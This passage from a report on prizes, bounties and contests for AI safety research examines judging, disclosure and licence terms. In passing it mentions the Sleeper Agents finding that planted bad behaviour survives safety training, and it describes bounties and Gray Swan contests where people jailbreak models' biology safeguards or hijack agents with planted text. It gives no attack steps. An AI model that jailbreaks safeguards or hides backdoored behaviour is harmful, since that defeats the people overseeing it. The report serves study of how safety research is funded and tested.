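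A few winners became more involved in the field. Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, who shared an ELK prize in 2022, both co-wrote *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper led by Anthropic which showed that deliberately planted bad behaviour can survive safety training. Jacob Hilton, another ELK winner, now works at ARC and helped announce its white-box contest. Ryan Carey won $2,500 in the last round of the AI Alignment Prize for work on corrigibility. Five years later, in a comment on Akash's *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (2023), Carey described a new paper arguing that corrigibility is not quite enough to guarantee safety.

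All of them might have done the same work without a prize. There seems to be no count of how many entrants stayed in the field, or of how many similar people who never entered did. Contests can also teach those who lose. One entrant commented under *ELK First Round Contest Winners* that they had spent a lot of time in what seemed to be blind alleys, but had learned some basics of modern machine learning. If recruitment is the main aim, a sponsor should probably pay for good feedback before raising the top prize. Mowshowitz and Slepnev sent comments to many of their entrants, and one winner said that a thoughtful comment could be almost more rewarding than the money.

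### Paying for work that already exists

A retroactive prize rewards research that someone has already finished, often without being asked. ARC gave $11,000 to four people whose ELK proposals predated its contest. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) describes a fund that normally awards prizes this way. The fund planned to award $40,000 at the end of September 2026 and at least $60,000 in mid-December, without requiring applications. Its manager looks for good work on research forums and elsewhere, and invites people to suggest candidates. Harms has since announced $48,000 in awards for existing work.

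This avoids some of the waste in an ordinary contest. Nobody writes a special entry that will be useless if it loses, and the judge can wait to see whether other researchers find the work helpful. But somebody has to notice the work first. A good idea is easy to miss if an outsider with no reputation posts it in an obscure place, and unpublished work on a sensitive method can't be found at all.

The fund's only manager also decides what counts as good work. According to *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, the manager is an experienced alignment researcher who had not made grants before. The manager has a favoured theory of corrigibility but promises to reward serious work on rival theories, including arguments that they are better. Research that is too reassuring about corrigibility is less likely to be funded, because it might create a false sense of security. That concern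 is reasonable, but it could also lead the manager to judge encouraging findings more harshly. The fund's separate grants are aimed more directly at newcomers. *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1* says that many recipients may not produce much of importance, which the fund accepts because one of its main purposes is to help outsiders enter the field.

Retroactive prizes may also pay for work that would have happened anyway. The second AI Alignment Prize gave its top award to Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter for a long paper, and a commenter on Mowshowitz and Slepnev's (2018) announcement of the results objected that the two had already been working on it. Someone, evidently the funder, replied that restricting the prize to additional work would save a little money but harm the long-term aim of making good alignment research a reliable source of income. It would also push winners to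 exaggerate the prize's effect on them.

The funder's argument depends on the prize being repeated. Researchers can plan around an annual prize, but an unexpected award to someone else gives them no reason to change what they do. The AI Alignment Prize lasted a little over a year, and the Corrigibility Research Fund is still in its first year.

### Delaney's case for safety prizes

Oscar Delaney's *AI safety prizes* (July 2026) argues that some features of AI make prizes more attractive than usual. If donors' investments grow quickly, they can pay a prize in a few years far more easily than a grant today, and Delaney thinks this could more than double the value of their money. More capable AI systems might also help judge entries by then, saving experts' time. Employees of AI companies could fund the prizes and let independent judges decide the winners, which would give researchers who worry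 about taking company money less reason to refuse it. Delaney suggests that some prizes exclude work done at the leading AI companies, since cash matters more to people outside them.

Delaney finds hardware that checks how data centres use their chips the most promising subject. A sponsor could promise to buy a set number of devices that allow a data centre to run AI models but prevent it from training new ones. Engineers can specify what such a device must do and test whether it works.

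Delaney doubts that anyone can specify a solution to alignment precisely, so a prize for one would have to rely on judges. A sponsor could offer billions of dollars and pay only if a varied panel of safety researchers agreed with great confidence that someone had solved the problem. Delaney thinks one huge prize at the end is probably the wrong design, because progress is likely to come in many small steps. An annual prize for the best alignment paper would reward those steps, but it would take a lot of experts' time, and entrants might learn to write what the judges like.

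Rethink Priorities had reached a similar view in autumn 2022, in a quick investigation of prizes worth tens of millions of dollars or more. It concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a suitable question, and warned that outsiders are unlikely to commit much time if winning depends on five alignment researchers liking their proposal. The author, who stressed that the estimates were very rough, guessed that a reasonably successful prize might attract 175,000 hours of research, which would cost about $5,700 an hour for a $1 billion prize. The author also expected a $100 million prize to attract nearly as many entries.

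The ELK contest partly addresses Delaney's doubt. ARC could not say what a solution would look like, but it gave entrants a definite target by listing situations that a solution had to handle. However, ARC was paying for proposals that survived the known objections, and it could still defeat them with new objections. A list of known objections is therefore a reasonable basis for a prize of a few thousand dollars but a poor basis for a billion-dollar prize.

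In a reply to Delaney, a commenter named Austin was enthusiastic about prizes in general but less so about essay prizes. Austin thought that supporters of prizes focus too much on money and too little on finding promising entrants, giving them quick feedback and making it easy to take part. As evidence, Austin said that the blog Astral Codex Ten's book review contest had been very good at finding talented writers, while some contests with much larger prizes run by the funder Open Philanthropy had produced less impressive results. Austin also proposed an annual "Nobel prize" for AI safety, in which a trusted panel would choose the best work and prestige would matter more than cash. Chris Leong replied that money can help a new prize gain prestige.

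The AI Alignment Prize supports Austin's point, since entries kept falling even after the organisers doubled the guaranteed prize money.

### How far do expert judges agree?

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how consistently experienced people judge alignment research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers reading each one. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

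The study then checked how often the members of the other pair shared each researcher's preference between two proposals. Random choices would agree about half the time.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

Researchers' judgements were clearly better than chance only when they felt strongly about them after a discussion, which happened in 65 of the 353 comparisons. Discussion did not improve agreement overall. These figures probably understate how well judges would do in a real contest, because one model wrote all the proposals and the researchers compared answers to the same question, while entries in an open contest are likely to vary more in quality. But judges face a similar problem when choosing among the best few entries,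 which receive most of the prize money.

To build a test for AI models, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher had a strong preference and had scored the two at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with that researcher 77% of the time in these relatively clear cases. So even when a judge is confident that one proposal is much better, another expert may prefer the other nearly a quarter of the time.

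Recordings of the discussions help explain why. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. A sponsor can reduce such mistakes by giving judges more time or having them talk to each other. More careful reading won't settle the 23% that came from different beliefs about matters such as how well a technique would work on new problems, or the 21% that came from different views about how to weigh importance, novelty and practicality. A sponsor could prevent some of that 21% by publishing in advance the weight it gives to each quality.

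AI models did worse. The best, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the 92 pairs. Most of the others were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though these two were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each result has a margin of error of about ten points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. Reversing the order of the two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question.

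Some readers thought the comparison was unfair to the models. In a comment on *TASTE*, one pointed out that the researchers had discussed their scores while the models had not, and that human agreement was no better than chance before those discussions. An author replied that comparing the models with pairs of researchers after a discussion would be more precise. Another reader calculated that each person had spent only about ten minutes on a proposal, which is very little time to form a considered opinion.

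Models have done better at research when a benchmark can measure the results, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Delaney's hope that AI systems will take over the judging therefore looks more plausible for contests that already have a good way to score entries, but those are the contests where sponsors need judges least.

### The cost of judging machine-written entries

In the *TASTE* study, four people spent ten minutes each on an entry, for a total of 40 minutes of expert time. At that rate, the 197 ELK proposals ARC received would have taken about 131 hours to judge. This would cost nearly $20,000 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid human researchers. A sponsor giving away $274,000 could easily afford that, but judging ten times as many entries would cost about $197,000, or nearly three quarters as much as the prizes.

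An increase on that scale is quite possible now that a model can write a plausible research proposal in minutes. Judges spend a little over three hours to find each entry that deserves serious attention if one in five does, and more than 13 hours if only one in 20 does.

Weak entries are also hard to reject at a glance. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 machine-written research proposals with human researchers' published work in the same areas. In a blind comparison, experts thought the machine-written proposals fell short least in presentation and most in their chance of success. The proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, so an unfamiliar idea was more often a bad one than an overlooked opportunity. A judge who skims for clear writing and originality would let through many weak entries.

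The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, has already had to limit submissions. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and its moderators were seeing more thin papers of narrow scope. On 1 October it limited each person to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap in response to AI. Submissions still rose to 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education. They might have risen further without the limit, but a cap per person can't do much to limit the total if more people are submitting.

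Bug bounties had the same problem earlier. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, ended its cash bounty in January 2026 after a flood of poor reports, many of them written with AI. By then, fewer than one report in 20 described a real vulnerability. The Node.js project kept accepting reports but began requiring submitters to have a minimum reputation score. This requirement saves time, but in a method prize it would exclude the unknown entrants an open contest is meant to find.

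Sponsors have gentler ways to limit mass entries. Mowshowitz and Slepnev allowed one entry per person in their last round, and ARC let people send several proposals but based the award mainly on the best. A small deposit, returned to anyone who makes a serious attempt, would also discourage mass entries, though it would burden poorer entrants more. Judges could also require a small experiment or a worked example, which would give them something to check besides the argument. Retroactive prizes don't require judges to read entries, but someone still has to search the growing number of papers for winners.

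When several entrants submitted similar ideas, ARC's rules allowed it to publish the idea with a counterexample that later entries had to overcome. A sponsor could do this before the contest opens by having AI models answer the question many times and publishing their most common ideas with objections to them. Models tend to repeat themselves, as Chen and colleagues' agents did. Judges could then quickly reject entries that repeated a listed idea without answering the objection, and spend their time on the rest.

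## How do disclosure and licence terms change who enters and what they share?

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow described a problem with selling ideas, now known as the disclosure paradox. A buyer cannot tell what an idea is worth without learning what it is, but then no longer needs to pay for it. For example, a researcher might discover a training trick that halves the number of harmless requests a misuse classifier blocks. An AI company would have only the researcher's word that the trick works until the researcher explained it, and then the company's engineers could use it without paying.

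A patent lets an inventor reveal an invention and still charge for it. But patents take time and money, and the inventor would struggle to detect a company using a patented training technique inside its own data centres. The inventor and the company could instead sign a confidentiality agreement before they talk. Companies are often reluctant to sign one for an idea they have not heard, because their own staff may already be working on something similar.

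### How a prize gets round the paradox

A sponsor that announces a prize sets the prize amount before seeing any ideas, and can then judge an entry by its results. Netflix knew from a file of predictions that BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos had beaten Cinematch by 10% before its judges had read the team's final code. The team knew it would get $1 million if the judges confirmed the result, so neither side had to trust the other's opinion of what the method was worth.

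Entrants can keep their methods private until they win only if the sponsor can score the results without seeing the method. In the contest on eliciting latent knowledge, the Alignment Research Center had to read all 197 proposals to judge them, and most won nothing. Those entrants had revealed their ideas before learning whether anyone would pay, as in Arrow's example. Few probably minded, since people in that field often publish such ideas for free, but someone with a method to sell might have stayed away.

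A buyer also can't learn everything it wants to know from a score. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, point out that people may have to experiment with an idea to learn what it is worth to them. Netflix tested some of the methods in its 2009 winning entry before deciding that the entry did not justify the engineering work.

### When a team claims the prize

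A prize leaves the entrant with a choice. Under the Netflix terms, a team could reach the target and still keep its method by giving up the money. If teams care only about their own gains and losses, a team claims the prize when:

prize money + value of the reputation gained > income lost by disclosing

Imagine five contests, each with a $100,000 prize and each with a different leading team. The teams' methods would earn them $20,000, $60,000, $90,000, $150,000 and $400,000 if they kept them secret. Suppose publication destroys all of that income, while showing the method only to judges destroys a fifth of it, because a judge might leak the method or reuse part of it. Leaving reputation aside, the teams would decide as follows:

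| Value if kept secret | Loss if published | Claimed under publication? | Loss if only judges see it | Claimed under judges-only disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $20,000 | Yes | $4,000 | Yes |
| $60,000 | $60,000 | Yes | $12,000 | Yes |
| $90,000 | $90,000 | Yes | $18,000 | Yes |
| $150,000 | $150,000 | No | $30,000 | Yes |
| $400,000 | $400,000 | No | $80,000 | Yes |

If the rules require publication, only the teams with the three least commercially valuable methods enter. If teams have to disclose their methods only to the judges, all five enter, provided they trust the judges. If they expected to lose 30% of a method's value instead of 20%, the team with the $400,000 method would expect to lose $120,000 and would not enter. That team breaks even at an expected loss of 25%.

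Reputation could change some of these decisions. The owner of the $150,000 method would publish if winning also brought consulting work or a job worth more than $50,000. The owner of the $400,000 method would need more than $300,000 of such benefits. A published method probably does more for a team's reputation than a secret one, because other people can check it and build on it.

The sponsor also gets less from judges-only disclosure. If the rules include no licence, it has paid for proof that a method exists, but nobody outside the team can use the method. If the rules give the sponsor a free licence, the team loses a customer, sometimes the only important one. Netflix was the one obvious buyer for a better predictor of its ratings, so licensing the predictor to Netflix for free might cost a team nearly as much as publishing it.

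### Commercial value is not safety value

The two methods that publication did not reveal were the most profitable, but not necessarily the ones that would prevent the most harm. A method's commercial value is what its owner can earn by controlling who uses it, while its safety value is the harm its use prevents, mostly to people who are not the owner's customers.

A better test of whether AI models can help with dangerous virus work might sell to only a handful of companies and governments, yet affect decisions about models that millions of people use. A classifier that blocks fewer harmless requests could be very profitable because it annoys fewer customers, even if it stops no more attacks than its predecessor. The method worth $20,000 in the table might therefore be the most useful for safety. Commercial value and safety value probably rise together in some areas, such as protection against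 attacks that cost companies money.

For many safety researchers, the commercial loss from publishing is close to zero, since they would have published anyway. They may have another reason to decline. Someone who has built a good misuse classifier may believe that publishing its details would help attackers, and may refuse a prize on those terms even with nothing to sell. The calculation needs another term for people like this:

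prize money + value of the reputation gained > income lost + importance to the entrant of any harm caused by disclosure

A rule that requires publication will put off some of the most careful people in the field, and more money may not persuade them if they think publishing would cause serious harm.

### MindsAI declines a prize

A leading team in the ARC Prize, the abstract puzzle contest mentioned earlier, turned down the money. The contest aims to encourage progress towards artificial general intelligence rather than AI safety. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) explain in *ARC Prize 2024* that they made open sharing a condition of the prize because the leading AI companies had stopped publishing most of their research.

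In 2024, a team called MindsAI solved 55.5% of the private test puzzles, the highest score in the contest. It chose not to release its code, which made it ineligible for a prize. The $25,000 first prize for top scores went to the ARChitects, a team that had scored 53.5% and published its work.

Keeping its method secret was apparently worth more than $25,000 to MindsAI. The team had already received much of the recognition, because the organisers' own report names it as the top scorer. It may also have been thinking about the next contest, since publishing would have given every rival the best available starting point. Nobody had claimed the $600,000 offered for reaching 85%, and the organisers planned to hold the contest again.

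ARC Prize (2024) concluded that its reward for open-sourcing was "not quite compatible" with well-funded start-ups, and reported that at least seven had changed their plans to work on its puzzles. A start-up with investors usually has more to lose by giving away a method than an academic does, so it has more reason to decline the prize and keep the method private.

The public still got a working program nearly as good as MindsAI's. MindsAI had pioneered test-time training, in which a model receives extra training on the examples in each puzzle just before attempting it. Other teams, including the ARChitects, knew of the idea and wrote their own versions. The ARChitects came within two percentage points of MindsAI's score.

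### Releasing the code before learning the score

For its next contest, ARC Prize (2025) required teams to release their solutions before they saw their final scores. During the contest, the leaderboard showed results on a "semi-private" set of puzzles. The organisers then calculated each final score once, on a separate private set. All code and methods that entrants wrote themselves had to carry a licence such as CC0 or MIT-0, which lets anyone use the material for any purpose without giving credit.

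Under this rule, a team can no longer obtain an official top score and then keep its method secret, as MindsAI had done. It also has to decide whether to publish before it knows if it has won, whereas a Netflix team could decide afterwards. Suppose each of the five teams in the earlier example thinks it has a 50% chance of winning the $100,000. The prize is worth $50,000 to each of them on average, but publication costs the same as before. Only the team with the $20,000 method would release it, compared with three teams if they knew they had won. A team that releases its code and then loses receives no prize money, although the public still benefits.

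The leading ARC teams could see their semi-private scores, but those scores could not settle who would win. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reported a score of 75.56 on the public leaderboard for one of the contest's two sets of puzzles. The winning score on the private version was 72.56%.

MindsAI took third place in 2025, scoring 12.64% on a new and harder set of puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team received $5,000 and that all the winning solutions were open source. MindsAI therefore released its work for a fifth of the amount it had passed up a year earlier.

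The new rule may have contributed to this, but it is hard to know how much. By 2025 other teams had published good versions of test-time training, so MindsAI had less to protect. It also had less reason to keep its method secret because it finished third, well behind NVARC, which won with 24.03% and had built on the ARChitects' published 2024 entry.

The stricter rule did not noticeably reduce the number of teams, which was 1,430 in 2024 and 1,455 in 2025, although total entries fell from 17,789 to 15,154. The organisers had also changed the puzzles, doubled the computing power and added $100,000 to the grand prize, and any of these could have hidden a deterrent effect. It is also impossible to tell from the totals whether a few strong teams stayed away.

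### The 2026 results

ARC Prize (2026) kept both conditions. The contest had two sets of puzzles and a competition for papers, and entrants in all three had to release their work before receiving a score. The organisers offered $2 million in total.

Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on the private version of the older puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25% and won about $450,000 across the contest, enough to buy even the $400,000 method in the earlier example. Tufa Labs won on the newer, game-like puzzles. All the winning solutions were open source, and Faisal mentions no team that refused to release its work.

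The two puzzle contests attracted 8,466 teams, nearly six times as many as in 2025, so a contest can require full publication and still draw a very large turnout. This does not show that the rule attracted people, since the prizes were larger and AI tools had made it much easier to write an entry.

AI companies could still get public scores without revealing how their systems worked, because the organisers kept a separate leaderboard with no prize money. On the newer puzzles, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard comparison with 81.2%, ahead of Tufa Labs' winning 72.56%. Prize entries also had to run offline on limited hardware, which the companies' online systems could not do, so the gap doesn't measure how much requiring open code lowers scores. The separate leaderboard still gives the sponsor some idea of what the best secret systems can achieve.

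ARC Prize also paid people to explain their methods. In both 2024 and 2025, the best paper won $50,000, twice the first prize for a high score. The judges marked each paper on six qualities, including how well it explained why the method worked and whether it might apply to other problems. The winning paper in 2025 described a tiny network that solved only 8% of the new puzzles, fewer than MindsAI solved, but its idea interested the judges. Entries to the paper competition rose from 47 in 2024 to 90 in 2025 and 708 in 2026.

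These explanations matter because a successful method may not depend on any single idea. Frieder's system combined a compressed open model, several agents that checked one another's work, and many changes to make it run faster on limited hardware. Frieder concluded that its performance came from many design choices working together. Someone who knew only the general idea would still have a lot to work out.

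### Prizes that barred patents

The economic historian Zorina Khan studied a much older set of prizes and found the same pattern as in the claim-or-decline table. The Society for the Encouragement of Arts, Manufactures and Commerce, founded in London in 1754 and now called the Royal Society of Arts, gave medals and cash for useful inventions. For much of its first century, it refused to reward patented inventions because it wanted everyone to be able to use the winning ideas.

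In *Prestige and Profit* (2017), Khan matched several thousand of the society's awards with patent records. People with commercially valuable inventions typically patented them and ignored the prizes. The society was left with less valuable inventions, and important discoveries were less likely to follow in the fields where it gave prizes. It eventually lost faith in its prizes and began campaigning for a better patent system.

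A British patent in this period cost more than £100, a very large sum. Inventors who paid it instead of accepting a free award must have expected a good return, so their choice is strong evidence that the ban drove away commercially valuable work. This evidence applies less directly to safety prizes, because Khan measured value partly by what the market wanted. The society's prizes may have been good at finding inventions that saved lives but made little money.

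A sponsor that lets winners keep patents may attract better methods, but fewer people may go on to use them. Boudreau and Lakhani reviewed several studies of whether inventions spread more widely after someone patents them. None found that they did, and most of the evidence pointed towards less reuse. Netflix let its winners keep ownership but took a licence to use their method. Other companies had to arrange their own licences.

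### Sharing during a contest or at the end

A sponsor that wants entrants to publish their work must also decide when. Early publication lets entrants build on one another's work, but it also lets rivals copy a good idea before its inventor has won anything. Boudreau and Lakhani tested the effects of timing by running three versions of the same contest at once.

In the TopCoder contest on antibody genes described earlier, the researchers randomly divided the 733 people who signed up into three groups of nearly equal size, balanced by skill rating. People in the first group could see their rivals' scores throughout the two weeks but could see their code only at the end. In the second group, anyone could open another member's program with a click as soon as it was submitted. The third group kept its code private for the first week and then shared it.

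Each group had $1,000 in prizes per week. In groups that kept code private until the end, the five highest scorers split the full $1,000, with $500 for first place. In groups that shared code immediately, the top five split $500, with $250 for first place. The other $500 went to the people whose earlier programs the winners said they had drawn on.

| | Shared at the end | Private for a week, then shared | Shared immediately |
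|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Score that one entrant in ten beat | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Immediate sharing reduced effort. Fewer people entered, and they submitted an average of three programs each, compared with seven when sharing came at the end. In a survey that 60% of them answered, they reported working an average of 10.0 hours, compared with 14.1 when sharing came at the end. If those averages hold for everyone, they worked about 330 hours in total, roughly half the total for the group that shared at the end.

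Yet immediate sharing produced the best program by a wide margin. Of the 33 people who entered, 30 read other people's code, opening 34 programs each on average. They quickly settled on the most promising approaches and made many small improvements to them. The others kept working separately, and many spent their time on approaches that never scored well.

Immediate sharing mainly helped the leaders. The median score was slightly lower with immediate sharing than with sharing at the end. The group that waited a week before sharing had the highest median and the second-highest best score. A sponsor might reasonably copy that arrangement, which lets people explore separately before they combine their findings.

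The results for effort are less certain than they may appear in the table. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a difference in entry as large as 46 against 33 about one time in nine. Boudreau and Lakhani treat the difference as statistically significant and report stronger evidence after adjusting for skill. The number of programs is also an imperfect measure of effort. People who could read their rivals' code and scores had less need to test ideas by submitting them, and some may have delayed submitting to avoid helping those rivals.

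Immediate sharing also came with a first prize half as large, so some people may have worked less because of the money. Each arrangement had only one group, and a single good program could have raised many of that group's scores once everyone had copied it. The researchers warn that immediate sharing will not always produce better results, but they expect the trade-off between effort and reuse to appear elsewhere.

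Innovation Growth Lab, which collects research for policymakers, sensibly concludes from the study that sharing during a contest is likely to help when an effective approach already exists, and that waiting until the end is better when nobody knows what will work. Entrants who can read one another's work may settle too early on a merely adequate approach. Chen and colleagues' AI agents, which could also read one another's code, sometimes did this, although their shared starting survey was probably another cause.

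### Paying for early disclosure

Boudreau and Lakhani required people to share, but a sponsor can also pay them to. Netflix's annual Progress Prizes worked this way. ARC Prize (2026) gave a milestone prize worth $37,500 to the three best open-source entries submitted by the end of June 2026, more than four months before the final deadline. It published links to their code and suggested that other people start by copying one.

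Tufa Labs won that milestone prize and then won the final contest on the same puzzles. Revealing its system in June did not stop it from winning, perhaps because the team understood the system better than anyone who copied it, or because it had better ideas by November. We can't conclude from one team that early disclosure is usually safe for the leader, but the chance of a share of $37,500 was enough to persuade Tufa Labs to take the risk.

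The June winners also showed some of the convergence that Boudreau and Lakhani had measured. The second- and third-place teams both started from the organisers' template and used the same AI model to choose each move from pictures of the game. Tufa Labs instead had the model write and run small programs. A shared starting point makes entry easier, but it may also lead many people to build nearly the same thing.

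The sponsor could limit the sharing of a sensitive safety method to other entrants, but in a contest with thousands of teams that is hardly different from publishing it.

### Six sets of terms compared

Sponsors have combined disclosure and licence terms in different ways. Kaggle, which hosts the ARC contests and many others, supplies standard rules that each sponsor can adapt. The Heritage Health Prize, which a Californian medical group ran on Kaggle from 2011 to 2013, offered $3 million for predicting how many days patients would spend in hospital. On InnoCentive, the terms depend on the problem and the company that posts it. US government agencies write their own prize rules within limits set by the main law on such prizes, section 3719 of title 15 of the US Code.

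| Contest or law | What a winner hands over | Who can read it | Who gets permission to use it | What the winner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix Prize | Description and source code | Judges read both; the public gets the description | Netflix, through a non-exclusive licence | Ownership and the right to license others |
| ARC Prize, 2025 and 2026 | Code and methods, before the final score | Everyone | Everyone, for any purpose | Credit for the work, but no practical control over it |
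| Kaggle's standard rules | Code and documentation | The sponsor, or everyone if the sponsor chooses an open licence | The sponsor or everyone, depending on the licence | Ownership |
| Heritage Health Prize | The algorithm and its documentation | The sponsor; other entrants could read interim winners' papers | The sponsor, through an exclusive licence | Use within the winner's own organisation |
| InnoCentive | A written solution, sometimes with experimental proof | The company that posted the problem | Usually that company, once it has paid | Often little, if the company buys the rights |
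| US federal prize law | Whatever the agency's rules require | Depends on the agency's rules | The government, only with the entrant's written consent | Everything the entrant has not agreed to give up |

The timing of a licence matters as much as its breadth. Kaggle's standard rules let a leading team decline to be named a winner within a week of the deadline, so a team that dislikes the terms can still refuse them. The Heritage Health Prize required every entrant to grant an exclusive licence at registration, covering any algorithm they developed with the contest data. Losing entrants therefore gave up the right to sell their algorithms and received nothing in return.

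In the earlier example, the team that owned the $150,000 method could enter a contest on Netflix's terms and postpone the decision. On the Heritage terms, it would have to weigh the whole $150,000 against only a chance of winning before it entered. More than a thousand teams entered the Heritage contest, perhaps because most had no medical business and could not have sold a hospital prediction anyway. The terms would have been much less attractive to a company already working in the field.

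InnoCentive faces Arrow's paradox directly, because the company that posted the problem reads the entries before deciding which to buy. Its contracts forbid companies to use solutions they have not paid for. Entrants depend on those contracts and on InnoCentive's interest in keeping their trust, since an outsider could rarely tell whether a company's laboratory had used a rejected idea.

US federal law gives entrants more protection than the Heritage terms did, because the government cannot acquire rights in their work just by running the contest. An agency can negotiate a licence, and can refuse to pay a winner who does not accept the published conditions. The law doesn't require agencies to publish winning methods. An agency could therefore let only its judges see the code, or require a public release as DARPA did in the AI Cyber Challenge, if it stated this in the rules beforehand.

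Secrecy and exclusive rights are separate choices when setting terms for a safety method, though they are easy to confuse. A company that runs a challenge on InnoCentive can buy the solution outright and never publish it. If the solution were a misuse classifier, secrecy would keep the details from attackers, but exclusive ownership would let one AI company stop its competitors from using the classifier to protect their customers. Netflix's licence was non-exclusive, and it would have been even if Netflix had never published the description of the winning method.

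## What secrecy do AI companies' own bounties impose?

AI companies' bounties pay people to find flaws in existing systems instead of developing new methods, but the companies must also handle details that could help an attacker. OpenAI and Anthropic let anyone report ordinary software vulnerabilities, and the finder can publish once the company agrees. Both companies let only approved applicants test their safeguards against biological weapons, and those applicants must sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic can keep those findings secret even after fixing the flaw.

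### The terms in 2026

In 2024, OpenAI excluded model safety from its security bounty because such issues were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026, mainly for AI agents that take harmful actions, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and ways around account restrictions. An attack that hijacks someone's agent with planted text must work at least half the time to qualify. The program still excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards.

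OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty pays up to $7,500, at the company's discretion, and follows the rules of its security bounty, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Under the 2024 version of those rules, researchers had to keep a vulnerability confidential until OpenAI authorised its release, which it aimed to do within 90 days.

OpenAI requires the people it accepts into its biology bounty to sign a confidentiality agreement. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the temporary bounty ongoing and doubled the top reward to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past its biology safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests. Applicants submit their name, affiliation and experience. Under the April terms in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.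 OpenAI (2025) had set the same condition the year before.

Anthropic has raised its top reward for a new universal jailbreak from $15,000 in 2024 to $35,000. Under the terms in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, accepted applicants get free access to a protected model and see the harmful biology questions it must not answer. They may tell people that the programme exists and that they take part. Without Anthropic's consent, they may not disclose the questions, details of the safeguards, the names of other participants or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed.

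Anthropic may use, share and publish everything participants submit, indefinitely and without owing them anything further. The terms don't transfer ownership of a report, but they leave the participant who wrote it with few ways to use it. Anthropic could publish a finding that the person who made it is not free to discuss. OpenAI's July invitation has no terms on ownership, though the confidentiality agreement may cover it.

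Anthropic treats ordinary software vulnerabilities differently. In its May 2026 security policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to agree the timing with the company first. It also promises never to stop them reporting similar vulnerabilities to other organisations, and claims the right to use their reports only to address vulnerabilities.

| Programme | Who may enter | Top reward | What the finder may publish |
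|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | Anyone who follows the rules | $172,000, including bonuses | Details that OpenAI has authorised for release |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Anyone who follows the rules | $7,500 | The same, if the 2024 security rules still apply |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Approved applicants | $50,000 | No prompts, answers or findings, under the April terms |
| Anthropic model safety bounty | Approved applicants | $35,000 | Only that the programme exists and that they take part, unless Anthropic consents to more |

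The security figure dates from November 2026, when OpenAI more than quadrupled its typical rewards for medium, high and critical findings. According to Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026), the company also promised to pay the difference to people it had rewarded in the previous 30 days. Its top security reward is now about 23 times its top public safety reward. The gap probably reflects how easily engineers can confirm and fix a software fault more than how much harm each kind of fault could do.

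### What the public learns from the results

The public learns little from the company bounties. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that OpenAI's public safety programme had rewarded only six reports. The average payment over the latest three months was $250, the minimum. The essay suggests that OpenAI's systems may be robust, that too few people may know about the programme, or that OpenAI may be interpreting its rules narrowly. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI does not publish which reports it accepts and rejects.

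Anthropic published totals from two early tests of its constitutional classifiers. In its 2025 paper, it reported that 183 people had spent an estimated 3,000 hours on a private bounty without finding a universal jailbreak. It then opened a newer version to the public for about a week in February 2025. Of the 339 people who took part, four passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the private testers, who faced an earlier version that blocked far more harmless requests. Still, Anthropic learned something from the public test that it had not learned from the private one, and it could report both results without publishing instructions for an attack.

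Gray Swan, a security company, runs public contests in which people try to make AI models break their rules. In 2025 it held one with the AI Security Institute, the UK government body behind the Alignment Project. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that entrants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 AI agents, of which more than 60,000 succeeded.

Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI put up $300,000 for Gray Swan's October 2026 contest. Entrants tried to hijack agents in simulated settings, with the models' usual safeguards switched on. Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI companies, sometimes using models without safeguards, for which it vets participants and has them sign confidentiality agreements.

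The public contests help Gray Swan find people for confidential work, and it now invites top entrants to join paid testing for clients. The best performer in its original contest was a lawyer from Melbourne. Someone with that background might struggle to get into OpenAI's biology programme, which asks applicants about their experience. The sponsor of a prize for a sensitive method could run an open contest on a harmless version of the problem, then choose which entrants to trust with the real one.

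### Levermore's three formats

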